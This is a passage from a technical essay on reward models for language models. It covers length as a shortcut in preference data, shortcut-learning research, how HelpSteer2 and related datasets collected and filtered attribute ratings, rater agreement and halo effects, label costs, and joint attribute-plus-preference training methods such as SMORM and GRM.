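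The correlation between real quality ratings and length varies between datasets, so the example's exact figures matter less than the pattern. The example also assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible weights. Research on shortcut learning gives reasons to doubt that training finds those weights.

### Why easy features crowd out better ones

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on 32-bit strings. Half of each string contained an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained a hard feature that depended on combinations of bits. The networks relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. A decoder trained on the last hidden layer could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network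 was using it.

In one study of image networks, colour and shape predicted the label equally well in the training data. After training, colour could be read almost perfectly from the network, while shape was harder to read from some layers than before training. The networks favoured whichever feature had been easier to read at the start. In a pretrained language model, the length of a response is presumably much easier to read than a subtle factual error.

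Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explain how learning one feature can keep a model from learning another. Once a quickly learned feature classifies an example correctly, the loss on that example is small, and little gradient remains for learning other features. In the Bradley-Terry loss, the factor $1-P$ has this effect. It is 0.5 when two answers score the same, but 0.018 if length alone has already given the preferred answer a lead of 4 points. The pair then has about a twenty-eighth of its original influence on what the model learns about correctness.

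*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way the most frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Length probably slows a reward model's learning about factual errors in the same way, since nearly every pair of answers differs in length, while any particular kind of factual error is rare.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of the effect. When two features overlap slightly across the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two-class classification by networks so wide that they behave almost linearly, so it does not apply directly to a fine-tuned transformer. Their remedy needs no extra labels and replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, so that the network gains less from becoming more confident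 based on one feature.

This suggests a second way for extra targets to help, besides the one in the worked example. The squared error on a correctness rating can stay large even when length already predicts which response in a pair is preferred. If length has a correlation of 0.6 with the rating $q$, predicting $q$ from length alone leaves 64% of its variance unexplained. The second head's loss therefore keeps producing gradients that favor a real quality feature long after the preference loss has largely stopped doing so. But if the ratings correlated almost perfectly with length, the second head could rely on length too.

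Hermann and Lampinen also found a reason for caution when they trained one network to report both the easy and the hard feature, which is close to what a developer does by adding an extra target. The network represented both features, but its internal representations closely resembled those of a network trained on the easy feature alone. If length similarly dominates the differences between vectors, the preference head will still base much of its score on length, even though the second head predicts correctness well.

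### When the good feature is present but unused

Sometimes the backbone already represents the good feature well, and only the last layer needs to change. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of land birds and water birds with backgrounds of land or water. In training, the background matched the bird 95% of the time. A normally trained network was 74.9% accurate on its worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately. Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small set containing all four combinations equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9%.

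The same procedure worked on text. For a classifier of toxic online comments, where mentions of demographic groups such as Muslims or women acted as a shortcut, the procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 70.1%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on the birds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on the comments, because shortcuts help on data that resemble the training set.

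These results are compatible with those of Hermann and Lampinen. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that a network can suppress a predictive feature, but find that in many realistic cases it does not. In their experiments, the good feature was hard to recover mainly when the shortcut matched the label in every training example and was also far simpler than the good feature. Length is a much weaker shortcut in the preference data that Singhal and colleagues examined than backgrounds are in Waterbirds, but a good answer is much harder to recognise than a bird.

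Later work narrows the claim. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied how well balanced the data were in each stage of training and found that retraining the last layer gave significant gains only when the new data were better balanced than the original data. With the same imbalance, it did no better than ordinary training. The benefit therefore comes from data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and assembling such data generally requires labels for the shortcut or a rough substitute for them. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

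Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, derived a condition for when retraining works. In their model, the label equals a function of the good feature plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, while the shortcut equals the label plus noise with variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the good feature the share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

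of the total weight. If the good feature is the less noisy of the two, retraining the last layer eventually brings the test error within a factor of $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ of the best possible. If it is the noisier one, retraining can leave a much larger error, because the backbone has learned too little of it. In some of their experiments, ordinary training in that situation left the backbone with worse features than it had before training.

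For reward models, both kinds of noise are large. Raters disagree about quality, and length only weakly predicts which answer they prefer, so it is unclear whether a typical dataset meets the condition. In this theory, a rating with less noise than the preference label would help by lowering $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$. The theory also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a task preserving the pretrained features improved out-of-distribution accuracy.

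Before buying correctness ratings, a developer can freeze the existing reward model's backbone and retrain only its head, on pairs in which the better answer is equally often the longer and the shorter one. If the split test then shows a small gap and good accuracy, the backbone already represents quality well enough, and balanced pairs are a better purchase than ratings. If accuracy drops sharply, the quality feature is probably weak, and an extra target can help. The near-chance accuracy of Singhal and colleagues' length-balanced WebGPT model seems more likely to reflect a missing feature than an unused one, although they did not retrain only the head and WebGPT is a small and noisy dataset.

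### When an extra target is likely to help

Extra labels can improve image classification. Goldfeder and colleagues trained networks to sort images into 20 broad categories. Accuracy was 71.9% without an extra target and 75.5% when the network also learned to predict which of 100 finer categories a human had assigned to each image. It was slightly higher, at 76.2%, when the extra labels were instead generated by a second network trained to produce labels that helped the main task. Goldfeder and colleagues also warn that badly chosen extra tasks can harm the main one.

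Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) say in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* that an extra target helps most when it matters for solving the task and cannot be read directly from the current input. They trained agents on 60 grid-world puzzles where the only reward came at the end. An extra head predicted a short description of the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, recent progress and inventory. Agents with this head outperformed ordinary PPO on all the medium-difficulty puzzles and 40% of the hard ones. The head made no difference on the easy puzzles, and neither method could solve the hardest. Useful facts, such as whether the target was visible, were also easier to read from the shared vector in agents with the extra head.

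Not every part of the description was useful by itself. On two puzzles that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, agents that predicted only the goal and subgoal did badly, while agents that predicted only their position and the effect of their last action did well. Two puzzles are a small sample, but the result shows that an obviously relevant target can still contribute little. For a reward model, the correctness of a claim seems to meet both conditions, since it matters and the model has to work it out, whereas a word count meets neither.

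Theorems also exist for training attribute and preference heads together, but a more general statistical result already shows how the benefit depends on the choice of attribute. Hermes, van Heerwaarden and Behrouzi (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Preferences*, studied how to rank $M$ objects by a primary attribute, such as overall preference, with the help of comparisons on secondary attributes, such as taste or smell. Their method pools all the comparisons into one Bradley-Terry model and then uses the primary comparisons to correct the result. Up to a constant factor, and under assumptions that include a suitably strong pull towards the pooled result, the largest error in any object's estimated worth is at most

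$$d + \kappa_1^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M p\,(n_0 + n_S)}}, \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \kappa_3^2 \sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M p\, n_0}}$$

for the primary comparisons alone. Here $p$ is the chance that a given pair of objects is compared at all, and $n_0$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of primary and secondary comparisons for each such pair. The factors $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_3$ grow with the spread in worth between the objects. The remaining term, $d$, is the largest difference between the primary preferences and the pooled ones.

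Collecting more secondary comparisons shrinks the square root but not $d$. Suppose there are three secondary attributes, each with as many comparisons as the primary one, and $\kappa_1 = \kappa_3$. The square root then halves, so the bound improves only if $d$ is less than half the original error term. Secondary attributes therefore help most when primary data are scarce and the attributes agree closely with the primary preference.

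Simulations by Hermes and colleagues support this. With 10 objects, 10 secondary attributes and 500 comparisons for each attribute, training on primary data alone gave an error of 0.24. When the useful secondary attributes were very close to the primary one, adding the attributes that passed a screening test reduced the error to 0.15. With 1,500 comparisons and a looser match, the error was 0.12 with primary data alone, 0.13 with the screened attributes, and 0.26 with every attribute pooled without screening.

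This model has no text or backbone, so it captures the value of secondary labels as extra votes on the same ranking, but not their effect on features. A shared backbone can learn from an attribute that disagrees with overall preference, because the attribute has its own head. The screening idea still carries over to reward models, but with different test pairs. Hermes and colleagues keep an attribute if adding it does not noticeably worsen predictions of held-out primary comparisons. If raters favour long answers, an attribute that also favours them will pass that test easily. A developer who wants to reduce reliance on length should therefore screen attributes on pairs where the shorter answer is known to be better.

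## Collecting attribute ratings and written reasons

A developer who wants to screen attributes this way first needs ratings. The best-documented public collection is HelpSteer2, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2024 for training reward models. The accompanying paper, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), gives enough detail to estimate how much work the dataset took.

### How NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2

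Most of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people share their conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA paired each prompt with two answers from different sources, usually two language models. About 1,000 raters in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, then gave every answer five ratings from 0 to 4:

- helpfulness, meaning overall quality
- correctness, which covers completeness as well as accuracy
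- coherence, meaning clarity and consistency
- complexity, from language a child could follow to that of a specialist
- verbosity, judged against what the prompt called for, so that two answers of equal length can get different ratings

Three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped prompts where the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. Scale AI also removed the work of raters it did not trust. In all, the two companies discarded roughly half of the annotations, leaving 21,362 rated answers to 10,681 prompts.

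At an average of 3.41 raters per answer, the final HelpSteer2 set represents about 73,000 readings and 364,000 single ratings. The true total was probably higher. If the three annotations kept per answer, about 64,000 in all, are half of everything collected, raters did about 128,000 readings and gave 640,000 ratings. One person making one binary choice per pair would read 21,362 answers and record 10,681 choices. HelpSteer2 therefore took 3.4 to 6 times as much reading and 34 to 60 times as many recorded judgements.

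Collecting attribute ratings doesn't add reading, because a rater has to read both answers to compare them anyway. The rater then gives ten ratings instead of making one choice. Each additional rater does add reading, but a developer who already pays three people to compare each pair can add attributes without paying for more, although checking facts for a correctness rating may take a while. The original HelpSteer dataset cost less to collect because only one of its about 200 raters rated each answer.

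### How well the raters agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of answers that one rater marks $i$ and another marks $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect if the two raters' marks were unrelated. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and unrelated marks give 0. Because the difference between marks is squared, a 4-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a 1-point one.

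| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After better instructions and quality control | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The low kappa values for coherence may reflect how little the ratings varied rather than careless raters. Kappa compares disagreement with the spread of the ratings, and nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. If the squared difference between two raters averaged 0.5 for both helpfulness and coherence, the spreads in the final data would give a kappa of about 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.41 for coherence. Whatever the cause of the low values, a reward model can't learn much from the coherence ratings because they hardly vary.

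Some of the improvement in the table is real, because NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified unclear cases during the collection, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. But keeping only the three most similar ratings automatically raises agreement too. HelpSteer2's raters also compared the two answers to each prompt directly, on a scale from −3 to 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports how agreement rose as these comparisons were filtered, without any rater changing a judgement. The raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar comparisons, and dropping pairs where even those were more than 2 points apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs that averaged out to a tie raised it to 0.878.

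Filtering can produce a high kappa even from random ratings. Suppose three raters pick random points on a continuous scale without reading the answers, so their kappa is 0. If the developer keeps only the two closest marks for each answer, kappa rises to 0.83. NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer2 far less aggressively, since about four fifths of its answers had only three ratings to begin with. Still, the unfiltered kappa better indicates how noisy a new batch of labels will be. Filtering also removes the pairs people disagreed about, a loss that kappa does not measure. These pairs may well include comparisons between a long, polished answer and a short, correct one.

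Averaging ratings reduces noise without this problem. If raters' errors are independent, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability $k\kappa/(1+(k-1)\kappa)$. With three unfiltered ratings, reliability is 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.38 for coherence, so a developer would need many more raters to make the coherence label as reliable as the helpfulness label.

An item's labels can also be reliable for one attribute and unreliable for another. Wang, Xie and Nakayama (2026), in *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions*, studied a model that rates generated videos on five attributes. For each training video and attribute, they estimated self-influence, which is how strongly training on an item changes the model's error on that same item. Mislabelled items tend to have high self-influence. Self-influence for visual quality was almost uncorrelated with self-influence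 for amount of motion, so a video with a suspect label for one often had an unremarkable label for the other.

Removing videos based on their overall self-influence lowered the model's average rank correlation with the test labels from 0.683 to 0.678. Reducing the weight of only each video's suspect labels raised it to 0.694. The gain is small, and high self-influence can also indicate a difficult item with a correct label. But the result is evidence against filtering a multi-attribute dataset by one attribute, as NVIDIA did when it used the spread in helpfulness ratings to decide which answers to keep. NVIDIA's filter raised agreement on helpfulness by 0.085 but on complexity by only 0.011.

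### What the ratings add to overall preference

Even a reliable rating is of little use as an extra target if it repeats what the developer already has. These are the correlations with helpfulness in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2:

| Property | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |
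| Characters in the answer | 0.195 | 0.085 |

The correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness means that helpfulness accounts for 89% of the variance in correctness (0.943² ≈ 0.89), so at most 11% is new information. Part of that 11% is rating error. Even if we take the filtered agreement of 0.793 at face value, about 8% of the variance in an average of three correctness ratings would be noise. A reward model trained on both labels is therefore learning nearly the same thing twice. This may make the learned score less noisy, but it cannot do much to separate accuracy from everything else that people like.

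Ratings for correctness and helpfulness overlap partly because of how correctness is defined. To get a 4 for correctness, an answer must contain no false information, leave out no necessary details and fully complete the task, which is most of what makes an answer helpful. Requiring completeness also makes it harder to reduce reliance on length, because complete answers tend to be longer. A rating for accuracy alone would probably overlap less with helpfulness. The raters also ticked boxes for specific faults, such as "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing", and separate labels like these seem more promising than a single rating that combines accuracy and completeness.

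Verbosity, by contrast, has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. Helpfulness therefore explains less than 1% of the variance in verbosity, so nearly all of that variance is new information. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately lets a reward model distinguish it from quality. The correlation can't show whether this training makes the model's score depend less on length. It does suggest that HelpSteer2's raters did not simply reward longer answers. However, it was calculated across all prompts, so it may not reveal a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

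Direct comparisons also contain information that the ratings lack. Overall, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A developer who collects only ratings and converts them into preferences will therefore have no usable label for many close pairs.

### The halo effect

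A correlation of 0.943 could also come from the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of an answer affects every mark. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how lawyers judge legal work, cites evidence of this effect from essay marking. Some correlation between marks is legitimate, since an answer full of errors is less helpful, but the part caused by the halo effect is a problem. If a fluent, confident answer gets a high correctness rating because it reads well, training on that rating teaches the reward model the shortcut of treating fluency and confidence as signs of correctness.

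One test needs only the individual ratings, before anyone averages them. The developer computes the correlation between a rater's helpfulness mark and the same rater's correctness mark, then the correlation between one rater's helpfulness mark and a different rater's correctness mark for the same answer. If each rating has its own independent error, the two correlations should be about equal. If the first is clearly higher, raters' errors carry over from one attribute to another. With the agreement in HelpSteer2's first ratings, the correlation between different raters could hardly exceed 0.47, the geometric mean of 0.465 and 0.472. A same-rater correlation of 0.8 in those data would therefore have been strong evidence of a halo. (The published 0.943 cannot play this role, because it comes from averaged and filtered ratings.)

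This test misses any halo that all raters share. If everyone is impressed by the same polished style, one rater's helpfulness marks will predict another's correctness marks well. To detect a shared halo, the developer can change one quality of an answer and see whether the ratings of its other qualities change. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one should lower the correctness rating but not the coherence rating, while rewriting a correct answer in clumsy prose should lower coherence but not correctness. Different people should rate the two versions so that nobody notices the edit. For maths questions, where a program can check the result, a simpler test is whether longer or better formatted answers get higher correctness ratings than other answers that are equally right.

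The order of the questions may also matter. HelpSteer2's guidelines list helpfulness first, so a rater who follows the list judges the answer overall before considering its specific attributes. The guidelines for NVIDIA's later HelpSteer3 data list helpfulness last. Randomising the order for a few hundred answers would take little extra work and would show whether order changes the correlations between ratings.

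### Written reasons

In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters wrote a justification for every comparison. Wang and colleagues removed the 7.6% of justifications in which the rater never stated which answer was better, leaving 24,698, or 2.7 per pair. The justifications averaged four sentences and about 480 characters. The published set has 7,118 pairs with a clear winner.

A language model then classified what one justification for each pair discussed:

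| Topic | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Stylistic appeal, such as friendliness or persuasiveness | 5.9% |
| Agreement with the user's views or style | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues take the last two rows as a sign that their instructions kept raters focused on substance. I am less convinced, because people write down the reasons they consider respectable. A rater who was swayed by a confident tone would probably write that the answer was accurate or informative. The written reasons are therefore good evidence of what raters noticed, but weaker evidence of what influenced their judgment.

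Rating instructions can also build a shortcut into the labels. Raters had to prioritise following the prompt's instructions, then correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. When the prompt specified no format, they were to prefer the better formatted answer. They were also to penalise unnecessary length and to choose the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. So a reward model that learns from these data to favour tidy Markdown has partly learned a preference that raters were told to apply. Before calling a feature a shortcut, a developer should check whether raters were told to reward it.

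*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is larger and required more writing. It contains 40,476 comparisons by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages besides English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed experience as software engineers. For each pair, a rater explained the preference in 10 to 50 words and the helpfulness of each answer in 50 to 250 words, without using a language model. If three people each wrote the minimum of 110 words for every pair, the whole set would contain over 13 million words. The final kappa was 0.890, again after keeping the three most similar judgements and dropping pairs with large disagreements.

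Free-form reasons are hard to compare or check. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits them into atomic reasons, each making a single point that can be checked against the answer. In one example, a user asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The human's reason is split into four points: answer A never names the game, uses hashtags and breaks the length limit, while answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the human but gave none of these reasons and instead praised B's emojis. The larger o3 gave three of the four.

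They had GPT-5 do the splitting for 1,000 HelpSteer3 items, told it to discard vague remarks and repetition, and kept items with three to seven points. They checked 93 by hand and found them faithful to the originals. They also had people write atomic reasons directly for 350 pieces of creative writing, and say this added no burden beyond organising the reasons. But three people annotated each piece, and only 207 pieces remained after removing those on which the annotators disagreed, so each usable piece took about five annotations.

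Written reasons are attractive for work on shortcuts because a reason such as "breaks the length limit" is either true or false, whereas a correctness rating of 2 could mean many things. However, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference's free-form justifications was less accurate than one trained on the choices alone.

### Labels from a language model

A language model can produce all of these labels too. In UltraFeedback, which Cui and colleagues released in 2023, GPT-4 rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. It produced about a million ratings, each with a short reason. If people had rated the same answers, with 3.41 raters per answer as in HelpSteer2, they would have needed about 870,000 readings, roughly twelve times as many as HelpSteer2 did. Wang and colleagues say machine labels are typically cheaper and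 faster, but they give no prices.

Licence terms can limit which ratings a company may use for training. Several providers prohibit customers from using a model's output to develop competing models, which may cover a reward model trained on its ratings. NVIDIA released the HelpSteer datasets under a licence that allows commercial use, and replaced ChatGPT's turns in the ShareGPT conversations with output from its own or other permitted models. A developer can also avoid the restriction by choosing a labelling model whose licence permits training competing models on its output.

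Errors in the labels are a more basic concern. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored 86% on RewardBench, which limits the quality of its labels, and that it favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. Today's models are much better judges than GPT-4, so accuracy is less of a limit now. Inherited preferences may be harder to remove, and agreement statistics won't reveal them, because a model that makes the same mistake every time still gets a perfect agreement score.

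Some evidence suggests that reward models inherit such preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best model, trained on human labels, with a Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. The Skywork model led by 0.8 to 2.2 points on the three parts of RewardBench's Chat Hard category where people had chosen the correct answers, and by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the three parts where GPT-4 had chosen them. The two models also differ in their backbones and other training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of GPT-4's judgements. But we would expect this pattern if the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences. In that case, a developer looking only at the category average would have mistaken those preferences for a better ability to judge responses.

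### What expert labels cost

I found no published price per label for any of these datasets. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local cost of living, and the NVIDIA papers give no amounts. If I assume that one reading with its five ratings takes four minutes and that an hour of a rater's time costs $25, HelpSteer2's 73,000 to 128,000 readings would have cost roughly $120,000 to $210,000, or $11 to $20 per final pair, before the vendor's fee.

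In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues timed 51 practising lawyers judging answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. For some tasks, a lawyer scored each of three answers with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points that legal experts had written for that task. For others, the lawyer compared the three answers in pairs. The median rubric score took 4.7 minutes and the median comparison 1.9 minutes. Yang and colleagues impute costs by valuing an hour at $125 for lawyers recruited through a data company and at $1,000 for those at large law firms. At these rates, a rubric score costs about $10 or $79, and a comparison about $4 or $32. A comparison on its own would take longer, because these lawyers saw each answer in two of the three comparisons.

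The lawyers' comparisons were cheaper to collect than rubric scores and also seemed to be the better label. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the answers, following instructions to produce three levels of quality. The comparisons favoured the answer with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same score.

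Length complicates this result considerably. The answer meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one, and nothing else changed, then

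$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L,$$

where $L$ is the contribution of length and $Q$ that of everything else. This gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$, so about 66% of the preference for excellent answers went with length. The estimate is imprecise: the 95% interval for the remaining share runs from 6% to 57%. Longer legal answers may also contain more useful analysis, so not all of $L$ is bias.

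If length were balanced, the excellent answers would win about 57% of comparisons, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Because the better answer was almost always the longer one in the original data, the rubric scores must have favoured the longer answer only about 54% of the time, against 67% for the comparisons. Rubric scores could therefore be more useful than comparisons to a developer trying to reduce reliance on length, even though they are slower and costlier to collect. But these rubrics may also have measured very little of anything. Finding out which is true would require rubric scores for the regenerated answers as well.

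## Training attribute scores and preferences together

A developer with both comparisons and attribute ratings can train one reward model on them together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a simple way to do this, called SMORM, in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, presented at ICLR 2026. They report that it makes the preference score more accurate and harder to exploit, and their results do favour SMORM over ordinary training. But a method that needs no ratings gets most of the same gain in accuracy, and NVIDIA found that a single overall rating worked about as well as five attributes.

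### The recipe

SMORM is a version of the added-loss recipe described earlier. Alongside the preference head $w$, it has an attribute head with a separate set of weights $v_k$ for each of $K$ attributes, such as the five in HelpSteer2. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w\cdot h(x,y^+) - w\cdot h(x,y^-)\big) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(v_k\cdot h(x',y') - a_k\big)^2,$$

where $a_k$ is the rating of answer $y'$ for attribute $k$. Training averages each term over its own dataset, so the rated answers and the compared answers can come from different sources. A developer with 400,000 old comparisons can therefore add 20,000 rated answers without rating any of the old ones.

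After training, the developer has to choose which score to use. Zhang and colleagues test the preference head alone, the mean of the attribute scores, and the average of the two. All three need only one pass through the backbone. The preference head alone did about as well under optimisation as the average of both, so a developer can discard the attribute head after training. Using the preference head alone is also safer for anyone worried about length, because a plain mean of HelpSteer2's attributes counts verbosity and complexity as merits and so gives wordier answers higher scores.

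At the default weight of $\lambda = 1$, the attribute loss can be much larger than the preference loss. If the ratings are kept on their raw scale of 0 to 4 and the heads' outputs start near zero, HelpSteer2's published averages and spreads give an initial attribute loss of about 42, compared with 0.69 for the preference loss. When the attribute head has learned only the average ratings, the attribute loss is still about 4.7. Helpfulness and correctness, whose ratings largely duplicate each other, account for more than two thirds of that 4.7.

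Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10. The preference head did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model at 10, and the attribute head did slightly worse than an attribute-only model at 0.01. Both heads beat their baselines in between, so performance does not seem very sensitive to the weight.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

The main experiments used two backbones, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. One set-up combined 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection, with UltraFeedback's machine ratings of 240,000 answers. The other combined 40,000 of those comparisons with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated answers. The table gives average RewardBench scores. GRM is a rival method that uses only the comparisons, and the GRM column shows the best of four variants.

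| Backbone and ratings | Preferences only | GRM | SMORM, preference head | Attributes only | SMORM, attribute head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

SMORM's preference head scores 3.5 to 9.3 points higher than ordinary training, but only 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than GRM. Because the number of test pairs is limited, each average has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so any one of the leads over GRM could be chance, although SMORM leads in all four rows. Zhang and colleagues also copied the preferences-only and GRM figures from Yang and colleagues' paper instead of training those models again, so small differences in set-up may contribute to the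 gaps.

The attribute head gains more from joint training, by up to 13.9 points. Trained alone on Gemma, it does little better than guessing. This is probably due in part to averaging the attribute scores equally, which rewards wordiness. NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter attribute-only model scored 88.8 with tuned attribute weights. On Mistral with UltraFeedback, training on attributes alone matches training on preferences alone.

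RewardBench's Chat Hard category says more about shortcuts, because most of its wrong answers are polished replies to a slightly different request:

| Backbone and ratings | Preferences only | GRM | SMORM, preference head | Attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 38.0 | 42.1 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2B, HelpSteer2 | 37.5 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 39.0 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 52.4 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 65.1 |
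| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 51.7 | 52.4 | 60.1 | 60.1 |

The rise from 38.0 to 45.5 is a real improvement, but random guessing would score 50. The Gemma models still score the polished wrong answer higher more than half the time.

The last row is the most encouraging result for attribute ratings. GRM barely helps there, while SMORM gains 8.4 points and matches the attribute-only model. In the UltraFeedback rows, GPT-4 supplied both the ratings and some of the benchmark's right answers, which could inflate the scores. HelpSteer2's ratings come from people, so this overlap can't explain the gain in the last row. However, NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer2 heavily, so the gain may come from its labels being better than Unified-Feedback's.

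Zhang and colleagues also advertise a 7B model that beats a 70B one. The margin is 89.0 to 88.8, and the smaller model had 40,000 comparisons that the larger one never saw. It also had a small network that chose the attribute weights for each prompt. The same training recipe scored 79.9 with equal weights, so the weighting supplied 9.1 points. (In the same comparison, the row for NVIDIA's 340B model is shifted by one place, and its Reasoning score of 93.7 appears as its average. The correct overall score is 92.0, as Wang and colleagues report in *HelpSteer2*.)

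### GRM, a rival that needs no new labels

In GRM (generalizable reward model), described earlier, Yang and colleagues train the original text-writing head alongside the reward head, giving the text-generation loss a weight of only 0.01. In one version, this loss falls as the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability. In another, which borrows the objective of direct preference optimisation (DPO), it falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model. Each version has either a linear reward head or one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, giving four variants.

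GRM's extra loss contains no information about why an answer won, but GRM's best variants still achieve 72% to 91% of SMORM's gain in average RewardBench score. For a developer deciding whether to buy ratings, the relevant comparison is between SMORM and GRM, and the difference is small except on Chat Hard.

GRM does not remove reliance on style, either. Zhang and colleagues list RM-Bench results for three public GRM reward models, which are 34 to 46 points less accurate when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style than when the right answer does. The gap for Skywork's ordinary reward model is 42 points. These models differ in their training data, so it is unclear from these figures whether GRM reduced the gap.

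Zhang and colleagues call GRM unstable. When they varied the weight of its text loss from 0.01 to 10, its RewardBench score moved between about 45 and 65 and never reached that of an ordinary reward model. But weights of 1 and 10 are 100 and 1,000 times the recommended value. At that value, the figures they copied from Yang and colleagues show GRM beating ordinary training in seven of eight cases with 40,000 comparisons. The GRM models that Zhang and colleagues trained may therefore be worse than the originals, and they used these models in their optimisation tests.

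### Optimising against the joint model

For the test on unfamiliar prompts, Zhang and colleagues trained 2B reward models on Skywork80K, a set of 80,000 comparisons, and on HelpSteer2. They kept only the HelpSteer2 answers that also appear in Skywork80K, so the ratings added labels but no new text. The prompts for optimisation came from Unified-Feedback. They ran best-of-n up to n = 405, and PPO on 20,000 prompts without a KL penalty, so there was no penalty on the policy for drifting from its starting point. The gold model was a 7B reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

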